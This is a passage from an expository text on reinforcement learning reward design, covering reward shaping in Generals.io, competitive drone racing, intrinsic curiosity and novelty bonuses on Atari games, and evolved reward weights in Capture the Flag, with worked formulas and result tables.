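To measure the effect of shaping, Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller agents on smaller maps. Four learned from results alone, and four also received potential-based shaping. The potential depended on the agent's leads in army and land, and was zero at the end of the game. If a and a′ are the two players' armies, and l and l′ are their land, then

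Φ = 0.3 × log(a/a′)/log 1.6 + 0.3 × log(l/l′)/log 1.3

with each fraction limited to the range from -1 to 1. An agent with 20% more army and 10% more land than its opponent has a potential of about 0.23, compared with a reward of 1 for winning.

The shaped agents were slightly behind at first, then moved ahead. After 24 hours of training on one GPU each, they led by about 150 Elo points on average and won 75% of games against the unshaped agents. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to about 90 points and the win rate to 65%.

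The shaped agents' lead varied widely between runs. The researchers paired each shaped agent with an unshaped one that had the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. After 48 hours, the agents were level in two pairs, and the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 points in the other two. With only four pairs, the average lead has a standard error of about 55 points, so the experiment can't establish how quickly the benefit fades or whether it would disappear.

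Straka and colleagues suspect that the gap would narrow further with more training. Their final agent succeeded without shaping after training on roughly ten times as many turns as these agents. They didn't train a shaped agent for that long, so it might have done better.

The earlier result, in which the shaped agent won 71.9% of games, fits this pattern. That comparison also used short training on one GPU, and the shaped agent's advantage was about as large as it was after 24 hours in the later test. Only the later test measured the agents again after more training. A team with a day or two of computing time would have good reason to use shaping in this game, while a team with several weeks might not need it.

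Better training methods can also reduce the need for shaping. In another test, the researchers trained agents only on the moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. Many moves happen after one side has effectively won and barely affect the result, so skipping them saves computing time. After 24 hours, these agents were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of agents trained on every move. The gain looks at least as large as the one from shaping, although the two tests used separate Elo scales. Unlike shaping, this method doesn't require designers to decide which events in the game are good.

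### Drone racing with and without an opponent

Self-play has also produced skilled behaviour in a physical sport. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained small drones to race through gates in simulation, then flew them in a real indoor arena. Racing drones usually learn from a progress reward, which pays for every reduction in the distance to the next gate. The researchers replaced it with these rewards:

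- 10 for passing a gate while in the lead, or 5 for passing it while behind
- 50 for completing a lap first
- small penalties for crashing and for commanding fast rotation

This reward, which Pasumarti and colleagues call sparse, still includes points for passing gates. On their track with six gates, a drone that leads throughout a lap earns 60 for the gates and 50 for finishing first. A drone that follows throughout earns 30. The agent therefore gets feedback on which way to go several times per lap, but it can choose its own line between gates.

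The researchers compared this agent with three others. Two trained alone, one with the progress reward and one with the sparse reward. The third trained against an opponent and was rewarded for progress and overtaking. Each pair of agents raced 50 times in simulation on each of four courses (two tracks, each with and without obstacles). The agent trained with the sparse reward against an opponent won 91.17% of its races on average.

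The sparse reward had no such advantage when the agent trained alone. The table shows how well the solo agents flew without a rival on the course. Success means completing three laps.

| Course | Progress reward: lap time | Progress reward: success | Sparse reward: lap time | Sparse reward: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | No laps completed | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
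| Complex track | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
| Complex track with obstacles | No laps completed | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

On the open tracks, the solo agent with the sparse reward was 11% to 13% slower. It did much better on the figure of eight with obstacles, but it never completed three laps of the hardest course. Adding an opponent to its training produced the agent that won 91.17% of races, including on courses with obstacles.

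Training against an opponent was not enough by itself. The agent that did so with rewards for progress and overtaking often did worse than the agent that trained alone with the progress reward. The researchers suspect that the two dense rewards were hard to balance.

The obstacles forced drones to move away from the next gate before they could reach it, and the progress reward penalised this immediately. By the time a drone reached the gate, though, later gains had cancelled these losses, so a detour did not lower the total progress reward, apart from the effect of discounting. As with the straight-line potential in the lava game, the reward may have allowed a good route but made it hard to find in training.

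Racing for position also produced tactics that nobody had rewarded directly, such as blocking. The agent flew at up to 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent but only 8.7 after the opponent crashed. With no rival, it would receive the rewards for leading anyway, so it had less reason to take risks.

The real races were less conclusive, and each pair of agents raced only three times on the figure of eight. The competitive agent beat the solo agent with the progress reward in their direct races, but the two had the same average win rate. The competitive agent drew all three races against the agent with rewards for progress and overtaking, which flew erratically and lost to the others. The competitive agent had practiced against a capable opponent and was not prepared for a bad one, and in two of these races it crashed while clearly ahead.

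### Where human knowledge remains

Without reward shaping, an agent still needs help finding its first wins. Training against an equal opponent solves this exploration problem only if one of the two players can win. On a full-sized Generals.io map, two random players rarely capture each other's generals. Training games that reached 2,048 turns ended with no reward for either side, so untrained agents would have drawn most of their games and learned almost nothing.

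Straka and colleagues therefore used a curriculum based on the distance between the generals. In the first games, the generals were two to six steps apart, so even random moves could win. The distance increased over five stages to between 17 and 28 steps, as in the full game. The agent moved up a stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against a player that moved at random.

This is like starting the corridor game next to the door with the key in hand. It uses the designers' knowledge of what makes winning easy, but it doesn't change the reward. Because the last stage is the real game, the agent has no lasting incentive to do anything except win.

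All eight agents in the shaping test used the curriculum, so the test doesn't show whether shaping could have replaced it. The researchers found that training directly on full-sized maps was not effective. The agent rewarded only for the game result therefore also had help from the curriculum.

The designers also chose inputs to help the agent play well. The network receives a record of where it last saw enemy armies and the opponent's general, so it doesn't have to learn to remember them. It also receives the current point in the 50-turn production cycle and a history of the opponent's army and land totals. An experienced player uses this information to time attacks and guess what the opponent is doing out of sight.

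Learning from results also depends on having a game that takes little computation to simulate. The researchers replayed 10,000 human games in their simulator, and it matched the real game on every turn. Agents can practise there for millions of games without much computing power, whereas Dota 2 is far slower to run and its games last much longer. Shaping is more valuable when each game takes a lot of computation, because it reduces the number of games an agent needs.

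Training on the game result alone works worst in games without an opponent. A solo game doesn't adjust to the agent's skill, so nothing keeps the success rate near 50%. If the agent never succeeds, it never receives a reward, and if it always succeeds, the result no longer shows which behaviors could be improved. The designers have to build a series of levels of suitable difficulty, as they did with the distances in Generals.io.

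Designers could try to turn a solo game into a contest by giving two copies of the agent the same level and rewarding the one that does better. This would help once the agent sometimes succeeds. But if the level is a long corridor with a key and a locked door, two untrained copies would both fail to open the door, and the contest would be a draw. The designers could break the tie by rewarding the copy that came closer to the key, but they would then be using their own knowledge of the game to decide what counts as progress, as they do in reward shaping.

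## Rewards for novelty, learning and influence

A designer who doesn't know what counts as progress in a solo game can still reward the agent for exploring it. An intrinsic reward doesn't require a list of valuable events, so the same formula can work in a maze or a platform game. But it can also lead the agent to pursue things unrelated to winning.

### What makes a reward intrinsic

An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own experience, not on its success at the task. Most agents receive it on top of the task reward:

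total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much exploration counts toward the total reward. Researchers train the agent on this total but judge it by the task reward alone. Much of the research uses Atari 2600 games, where the task reward is the game's score.

Psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" for doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a three-year-old who is happy in a playground although college and a career are too far off to reward her. In reinforcement learning, the term refers only to a reward calculated from a formula the designer writes, which the training algorithm treats like any other reward. Researchers call some of these rewards "curiosity", but the name doesn't imply that the agent enjoys anything.

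### Counting visits

The simplest intrinsic reward is the visit bonus from the corridor example. In its general form, the agent receives β/√N on its N-th visit to a state. With β = 0.1, the bonus falls from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.05 on the fourth and 0.01 on the hundredth. It uses a square root because the uncertainty in an average of N measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about the state.

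Before discounting, an agent earns about 1.86 in total from a hundred visits to the same state and 10 from one visit to each of a hundred states, so it does best by spreading its visits across states.

Counting visits to each state works in a small grid but not on a video screen, where moving one cloud produces a new state. The agent sees most states at most once, so nearly all of them earn the full bonus and the agent gets no guidance. Pseudo-counts, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoid this problem by using a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. If seeing a screen once more nearly doubles its estimated probability, the method treats it as having been seen about once before. If the estimate barely changes, the method treats the screen as familiar, even if the agent has never seen that exact picture.

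### Rewarding errors of prediction

Another way to detect novelty is to train a neural network to predict what will happen next, and reward the agent when the prediction is wrong. Predictions tend to be poor in unfamiliar places and improve with experience, so the reward keeps moving the agent on. In the version by Pathak and colleagues, the system does three things after each action:

1. One network turns the screens before and after the action into short lists of numbers, called features.
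2. A second network predicts the later features from the earlier ones and the action.
3. The agent receives a reward that grows with the squared error of the prediction.

The formula is

r = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η (eta) sets the scale. Suppose there are two features, the prediction is (0.5, 0.2) and the actual values are (0.9, 0.5). The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.09, so with η = 1 the reward is 0.125.

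The choice of features matters because much of a screen may be irrelevant. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels could watch leaves in a breeze indefinitely, because nobody can predict how every leaf will move. Pathak and colleagues trained the first network to identify, from two successive screens, the action the agent had taken between them. The leaves don't help with this task, so training doesn't lead the network to represent them.

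They tested the method in a maze of nine rooms built from the shooting game Doom, where the only reward was 1 for reaching a vest. When the best route took 270 steps, agents with the curiosity reward always learned to reach the vest, and agents without it never did. At 350 steps, two of the three runs with curiosity succeeded.

Agents trained on curiosity alone also crossed more than 30% of the first level of the platform game Super Mario Bros. They learned to kill and dodge enemies without any reward for doing so, possibly because death sent them back to scenes they could already predict. They got no further than a pit 38% of the way through the level. Crossing the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

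### Playing without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of agent in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving it the score. They also hid the end of each game from the learning algorithm, because that signal can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent rewarded only for staying alive can score highly.

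With features like those of Pathak and colleagues, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, each hit left a more complicated pattern of bricks that was harder to predict, so the agent collected points as a by-product. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that practised in 2,048 parallel games discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

Scoring more than random play is a weak test, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents scored less. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works as well as it does because game designers lead players through a series of new experiences on the way to success. If so, these results are little evidence of how well curiosity would work on tasks that nobody designed to be interesting.

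An experiment with Pong, a simple version of table tennis, shows how rewarding curiosity can lead to different play from rewarding wins. One network controlled both paddles and received only curiosity rewards. A player trying to win would try to end each rally, but this network's rallies became so long that they broke the program running the game.

### The noisy television

Prediction error fails as a reward when the game contains something the agent can never learn to predict. Suppose the agent can toss a coin, and a feature has the value 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error never falls below 0.25 on any toss. Once all other errors have fallen below 0.25, tossing the coin is the most rewarding action in the game. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a television showing static.

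Burda and colleagues tested the example literally in a nine-room maze, where agents with curiosity usually learned to reach the goal every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, the agents learned far more slowly, although some still learned to reach the goal after long training.

Learned features partly solve this problem. When Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the screen in the Doom maze with white noise, their agent still succeeded, while a version that predicted raw pixels did badly. But these features leave out only what the agent's actions don't affect. The television in the maze changed when the agent pressed the button, so its picture could still enter the features.

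### Learning progress

Another repair is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues developed it further in the 2000s. In its simplest form, the reward is

r = error before learning − error after learning

The table compares the two kinds of reward in three situations, with invented numbers.

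| Situation | Error before | Error after | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar corridor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A new kind of enemy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Television static | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep watching static, because it can never learn to predict it. If the reward were for learning progress instead, the agent would study an enemy until it had nothing left to learn, then move on.

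Progress is difficult to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known computationally feasible way to do it. To find out what a network learned from one observation, the system has to train on that observation and then repeat the prediction, and the error usually changes very little. Progress can also be misleading early on. If an agent shows no improvement at a hard skill for the first thousand attempts, it gets no reward during that time, just as it would get none for watching static.

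### Influence on the world

Static also earns nothing if the reward measures how much the agent can control. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined such a measure in 2005 and named it empowerment. It is the channel capacity between the agent's actions and the state that follows them:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing actions

Here A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state afterwards. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the number of bits that someone who sees the state learns about the action. In communication theory, channel capacity is the most information that a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry. Empowerment treats the game as a channel through which the agent sends a message by acting and receives it by observing the result.

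If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in a given number of moves. Suppose an agent on a grid can stay still or move one square in any of four directions. In the open, it can reach five cells in one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. In two moves, it can reach 13 cells (3.70 bits) in the open and six cells (2.58 bits) in the corner.

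An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore moves into open space and avoids dead ends. It also avoids dying, because a dead player's actions change nothing. Only one state can follow, so the player's empowerment is log₂ 1, which is zero.

Chance outcomes don't count as influence. If the floor were so slippery that every action landed the agent on one of the five cells at random, the agent could still reach all five, but its position would carry no information about its action, so its empowerment would be zero. Television static adds no empowerment for the same reason. But a remote control that reliably selected any of 50 channels would give the agent 5.64 bits, more than the open grid does, so the agent might still end up in front of the television.

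In one early demonstration, a program that maximised empowerment balanced a pole on a moving cart without being given that goal. An upright pole can still fall or move in many ways, while a fallen pole leaves the program little to influence. Calculating empowerment exactly soon becomes impractical, because a choice of five actions at each of ten steps gives almost ten million sequences. Researchers have therefore used approximations, including in video games.

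Keeping options open can also conflict with winning. Chess players often win by exchanging pieces to simplify the position, which leaves both sides with fewer possible moves, and checkmate leaves none.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge became the best-known test of exploration in Atari games. The player searches a temple for keys and treasure while avoiding deadly obstacles, and the first level has 24 rooms. Even under perfect play, the rewards are hundreds of steps apart. A random player finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. The main results on this game date from 2016 to 2020, so they show how the methods work but don't represent the strongest current systems.

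With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent explored 15 rooms and averaged 3,700 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) then raised the agent's average to 8,152 in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. Their method, often shortened to RND, gives the agent a prediction task whose answer is never random.

RND uses two networks that receive the same screen. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to produce the same numbers. The reward is the predictor's error:

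r = ‖predictor(screen) − target(screen)‖²

The predictor matches the target's numbers well on familiar screens and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty even though the numbers themselves have no meaning. Under this method, a coin toss stops earning rewards because the agent soon sees the heads and tails screens many times, and the predictor learns the right numbers for both.

A bonus that responds to noise can be worse than no bonus. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 points without a bonus, but only 400 with a bonus for errors in predicting the next state. The researchers had made the game slightly random by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. Near the boundary between two rooms, the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it across, so it went back and forth between the rooms to collect the bonus.

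Even without the game score, RND agents consistently found more than half of the rooms. With the score, the best agent often found 22, and one run visited all 24 and completed the level. The level has six doors but only four keys, and the last two doors need two of those keys. To finish, the agent has to walk past two doors that are easier to find and give up the points for opening them. The novelty bonus was too small to make up for those points, so agents rarely saved their keys.

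### Attraction to danger

Once the RND agents had collected all the points they could get reliably, they often started interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull and went in and out of laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent has seen them less often than safe ones.

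The way Burda and colleagues counted rewards may have contributed to their results. In most agents the return stops at the end of a game, so an agent that dies loses everything it could have earned later. Their intrinsic return instead continued into the next game. Dying then meant only replaying the familiar opening, so the agent was more likely to attempt a difficult jump towards an unseen room. Agents trained this way explored more rooms.

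The researchers trained one value function for points, which counted rewards only until the agent died, and another for novelty, which also counted rewards after death. They then added the two estimates together. If points had also carried over, an agent could have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose and repeated this for ever.

### Bonuses that run out

A novelty bonus can also become negligible before the agent has solved the game. Suppose a hall has two exits, and the agent spends 10,000 games exploring beyond the one on the left. With β = 0.1, the bonus for entering the hall falls to 0.001. The agent then has almost no incentive to return to the hall, although it has never tried the exit on the right.

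Pathak and colleagues saw a related failure in Super Mario Bros. An agent trained on curiosity in the first level covered an average distance of 319 in the third level without further training. After more curiosity training there, its average fell to 98. The agent could not get past a difficult point and had learned to predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated.

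One fix is Go-Explore, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021). It stores interesting states, returns to one of them without relying on a bonus, and explores at random from there. After finding a solution, it trains an agent to imitate that solution in a randomized version of the game. The method assumes that the agent can reliably return to a stored state, which is easier in a simulator than in a game with an unpredictable opponent.

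Another fix changes what the bonus measures. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan (2022) proposes rewarding the agent for visiting states evenly, as measured by a form of entropy, to keep the incentive going throughout training.

### Never Give Up

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, kept a fading bonus but combined it with one that starts again in every game. The episodic part is

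episodic bonus = 1/√n

where n is roughly the number of similar states the agent has already visited in the current game. The system judges similarity by the same kind of learned features that Pathak and colleagues used. It then multiplies the result by a lifelong factor, which comes from RND and always lies between 1 and 5.

Suppose n is 4, so the episodic bonus is 0.5. If the state is still unusual over the agent's whole training and the factor is 3, the intrinsic reward is 1.5. As the state becomes familiar over many games, the factor falls to its minimum of 1 and the reward falls to 0.5. The hall in the example with two exits is therefore still worth visiting again in each new game.

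Badia and colleagues also tested the learned features in mazes whose walls changed colour at random at every step. An agent trained with RND alone learned to avoid the walls but not to explore. RND's prediction task has a deterministic answer for each screen, but the changing colours kept producing new screens, so the agent could find novelty by moving back and forth between two squares. The agent with learned features ignored the colours and followed each branch of the maze to its end before turning back.

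A bonus that never runs out keeps distracting the agent from the score. Never Give Up therefore trains 32 policies in a single network, with β, the weight on the bonus, ranging from 0 to 0.3. The policies with high values explore, and the policy with β = 0 learns to maximise the game score alone. Badia and colleagues measured the agent's performance with the β = 0 policy, which has no incentive to jump over skulls for novelty, although the exploring policies still might.

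The table shows average scores on six games known for difficult exploration. The three agents used closely related learning algorithms, and each trained for 35 billion frames.

| Game | Average human | No intrinsic reward | RND bonus | Never Give Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,400 | 13,300 | 15,600 | 14,100 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,800 | 2,300 | 10,400 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | 6,500 | -3.5 | -0.5 | 8,400 |
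| Private Eye | 69,600 | 32,500 | 19,500 | 100,000 |
| Solaris | 12,300 | 6,000 | 4,300 | 4,900 |
| Venture | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,700 | 1,700 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the RND bonus was enough. The main advantage of Never Give Up was in Pitfall! and Private Eye. In Pitfall!, the agent crossed 14 rooms before finding its first reward, and Badia and colleagues believe it was the first to get a positive score there without human demonstrations or special access to the game. Neither bonus helped in Solaris. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

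Intrinsic rewards can hurt performance in games that award points often. A single-policy version of the agent, which pursued points and novelty together, lost at Pong by about 9 points on average, while the agent without intrinsic reward won by about 21, the largest possible margin. Training 32 policies fixed this in Pong, but the full agent still scored 533 in Breakout, compared with 838 without intrinsic reward.

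### Agent57 and the human benchmark

Some games need much more exploration than others, but Never Give Up used all 32 policies equally. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added a selector that chooses a policy before each episode based on the policies' recent scores. Each policy has its own β and its own discount factor, so the choice also determines how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. In several games, the selector mostly chose exploratory policies early in training and later shifted to policies that focused on the game's score.

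The researchers also used separate networks to estimate future points and future intrinsic rewards. To show why this helps, they used a room that was empty except for one coin. Taking the coin earns a point and ends the game. The best policy for points goes straight to the coin, but the best policy for novelty avoids it and visits every other square. When a single network had to learn both estimates, a large intrinsic reward stopped the agent from learning to take the coin. With separate networks, the agent reliably learned to take it over a much wider range of intrinsic reward weights.

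Agent57 was the first agent to pass the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set. The benchmark converts scores into percentages:

human-normalized score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A random player has a score of 0% and the reference human has 100%.

Intrinsic rewards explain only part of this result. A similar agent with the selector but no intrinsic reward passed the benchmark on 54 games, and its median score was 2,358% of the human level, compared with 1,933% for Agent57. The intrinsic rewards seem to have helped in a few very hard games but lowered scores somewhat in the others.

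Skiing was the last game Agent57 mastered, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. The player learns the penalty for missed gates only at the end, so the main problem is credit assignment. An ordinary agent without intrinsic reward also passed the benchmark in Skiing with a discount factor of 0.9999, but that setting made its training unstable in other games. Agent57 could use the setting for Skiing without using it in other games.

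An agent can pass this benchmark without playing as well as the best humans. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human reference is 4,753 points, while scoring above 16,000 requires reaching the second level. Badia and colleagues acknowledged that the reference scores may underestimate what people can do, and that all algorithms at the time were far from optimal play in some games. They also reported the highest average each agent reached during training, which overstates the performance of agents whose scores rise and fall. OpenAI Five and GT Sophy passed a harder test by beating champions.

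### Work since Agent57

Later research greatly reduced the amount of play needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a successor to Agent57. In Asterix, MEME scored about 862,000 after 200 million frames, or 39 days of play, while Agent57 scored about 763,000 after 90 billion frames. In some games, however, less play meant a lower score. In Alien, MEME had 84,000 points after a billion frames to Agent57's 3,000, but Agent57 eventually reached 253,000.

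Work from 2026 examines when exploration bonuses help. Bahrpeyma groups them with other rewards that change during training, since a state's novelty falls as the agent learns. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies how exploration bonuses combine with an agent's memory. In one of its games, MysteryPath-Grid, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path that changes every game, and each step off the path sends it back to the start. A novelty bonus can encourage the agent to test new squares, but testing them is useless unless the agent remembers which ones were safe.

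## Internal rewards that are learned or written by a machine

A novelty bonus saves designers from listing the events that matter, but they must still write its formula and set its weight. They can leave more of these choices to an outer process that selects internal rewards by how well agents trained on them do at the true objective, such as winning. More recently, researchers have used language models to write rewards or pick out situations that look promising. People still make some choices in all these methods, including what counts as success.

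### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward a designer should give an agent if it need not match the designer's own objective. Their answer depends on the learning agent, the environments it may face, the rewards available to choose from, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole life. The optimal reward r* is the one that maximises

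E[F(h)]

where h is everything that happens while the agent learns from that reward in a randomly chosen environment. Because h includes the agent's early mistakes, a reward that teaches quickly can beat one that leads to slightly better play in the end. Researchers call the search for r* the optimal reward problem, which is also the title of Sorg's 2011 dissertation.

One of their experiments used Hungry Thirsty, the game that Booth and colleagues later borrowed, and took the number of steps without hunger as the agent's fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards on agents that each lived for 75,000 steps. The best reward had these values:

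| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | -0.05 | -0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, and when it is hungry, also being thirsty lowers its reward by 0.04 per step. This gives it a reason to drink before it has learned that drinking makes eating possible. Every reward function that outperformed the best hunger-only one also penalised thirst. But when the penalty was too large, avoiding thirst became so rewarding that the agent neglected food.

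The agent used Q-learning, which would eventually find the best policy even if only eating were rewarded. The thirst penalty helped because the agent's lifetime was limited.

### A bird that can't plan far enough

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that internal rewards generally help by making up for an agent's limits. In their example, a bird hunts for worms in a 3 × 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see the worm but can plan only a fixed number of moves ahead. Reaching a worm can require planning eight moves ahead, so a bird that plans only three moves ahead often finds no plan that reaches the worm and moves at random.

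The researchers gave the bird this internal reward:

β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second part is worth 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.95 for one last taken 20 steps ago, before multiplying by β₂. It encourages the bird to search systematically instead of wandering back and forth.

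Birds with intermediate planning depths ate far more worms when given the best internal reward. In some cases it helped at least as much as planning two moves further ahead. It didn't help a bird that couldn't plan, because that bird moved at random whatever its reward. It also didn't help a bird that could plan eight moves ahead, because that bird already played perfectly.

In a second version, the bird could plan far ahead, but it saw the worm only when both were on the same square and could not remember which corridors it had checked.

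| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Best internal reward | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for unfamiliar actions, although the designers cared only about worms. Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward does not guarantee that its best policy is also best for the true objective, so a more capable bird might do worse with it.

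The optimal reward therefore depends on the learner. Booth and colleagues treated a reward that works with only one algorithm as overfitted, but in this framework such a reward may be what the designer wants. Sorg and colleagues also conjectured that internal rewards help less as agents become less limited. The shrinking lead of the shaped Generals.io agents fits this idea, although those agents improved through more training, not deeper planning.

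### Evolving rewards in Capture the Flag

DeepMind applied the same idea to a team video game in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), training agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Players try to carry the other team's flag to their own base, and they can tag opponents to send them back to the opposing base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agent, called FTW (For The Win), receives screen images as input and takes 4,500 actions per game on randomly generated maps.

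Training combines three parts:

1. **Events.** The game reports 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. Each agent has its own table of 13 weights, which converts the events into internal rewards.
2. **Inner loop.** Agents play in teams of two, and reinforcement learning adjusts each agent's policy to maximise its own internal rewards. Winning the game adds no reward of its own.
3. **Outer loop.** Thirty agents train at the same time, and the system rates them by their results. It periodically compares pairs of agents. If the difference passes a set threshold, the weaker agent copies the stronger one's network, reward weights and training settings. Each copied weight or setting then has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.

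Suppose an agent has a weight of 1 for tagging an opponent, and a copy of it has a weight of 1.2. If the copy wins more often, other agents are likely to copy it. Four increases of 20% would roughly double the original weight.

The reward weights can keep changing as the agents improve. Early in training, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them capture a flag doubled.

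The outer loop also has a credit assignment problem. Because an agent copies the network and the reward weights together, a poor weight can spread if it belongs to an agent that wins for other reasons. The later weights may therefore not be the best ones for that stage of training.

The agents did well against people, though their opponents were not champions. Forty people with experience of similar games took part in a tournament, where teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than the teams of two agents they faced. Two professional game testers then practised for 12 hours against a fixed pair of agents, but won only 25% of games and drew 6%. On a single map that stayed the same, however, they worked out the agents' preferred routes after six hours and could win consistently.

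Some of the agents' advantage came from speed and accuracy. They responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their tagging attempts succeeded, compared with 48%. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) therefore trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against them, and the testers won 30%. In the 2018 tournament, "strong" meant the best 20% of participants, or eight people, so these matches don't show how the agents would have done against leading professionals.

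### What the learned weights contributed

An agent trained in self-play with only the game result as its reward learned nothing. This is weak evidence that the game needs extra rewards, because training used a discount factor of 0.99. At 15 decisions a second, that gives a horizon of about seven seconds, and at the start of the game a final win is discounted to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of its full value. OpenAI used a one-hour horizon for the Dota 2 agent it trained only on game results.

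The fairest test of the learned weights compares two agents with the same network and the same population training. One used the game's default points as its reward, and the other's weights evolved:

| Event | Default points | Sign of the evolving weight |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 6 | + |
| A teammate capturing the flag | 5 | + |
| Tagging an opponent who has the flag | 2 | + |
| Picking up the flag | 1 | + |
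| Returning the flag | 1 | + |
| Tagging an opponent without the flag | 1 | + |
| A teammate picking up or returning the flag (two events) | 0 | + |
| Being tagged, with or without the flag (two events) | 0 | - |
| Opponents capturing, picking up or returning a flag (three events) | 0 | - |

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agents on a version of the game without opponents, which the agents had not trained on. Pairs with default points captured 14 flags per game, and pairs with evolved weights captured 23. The full FTW agent, whose network also processed the game at two speeds, captured 37. In this test, the change to the network increased captures more than the evolved rewards did.

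The default points are also a weak baseline for a learned reward, because they don't penalise an agent for being tagged or for letting the other team score. An expert who spent as long tuning rewards as OpenAI or Sony did might have closed some of the gap.

The inner loop depended on human knowledge of the game, since people chose the 13 events and decided which were good or bad. The 2019 account describes the agents as learning from a single signal per match, whether their team won, but this is true only of the outer loop. That loop could change a weight only by multiplying it by 1.2 or 0.8, so it could never turn a reward into a penalty. OpenAI Five had negative weights for kills because a kill also brought other rewards. If the weights for tagging had needed the same correction, the outer loop could have shrunk them towards zero but not made them negative.

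### Adjusting a reward by its gradient

Evolution needs a population of agents to compare. A gradient method can instead adjust the reward of a single agent by calculating how a small change in that reward would affect the true return. Barto (2010) describes an early version, which started from random rewards and found high-performing ones in tests that included the hunger and thirst game. In 2018 Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh applied this approach to a neural network that produces the intrinsic reward.

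Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, give a simple form of the calculation. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward's. One step of learning changes the policy to

θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the internal return with respect to θ)

where α is the learning rate. The internal return depends on φ, so the new policy θ′ does too. The chain rule then gives the effect of the reward on the true return:

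effect of φ on the true return = (effect of θ′ on the true return) × (effect of φ on θ′)

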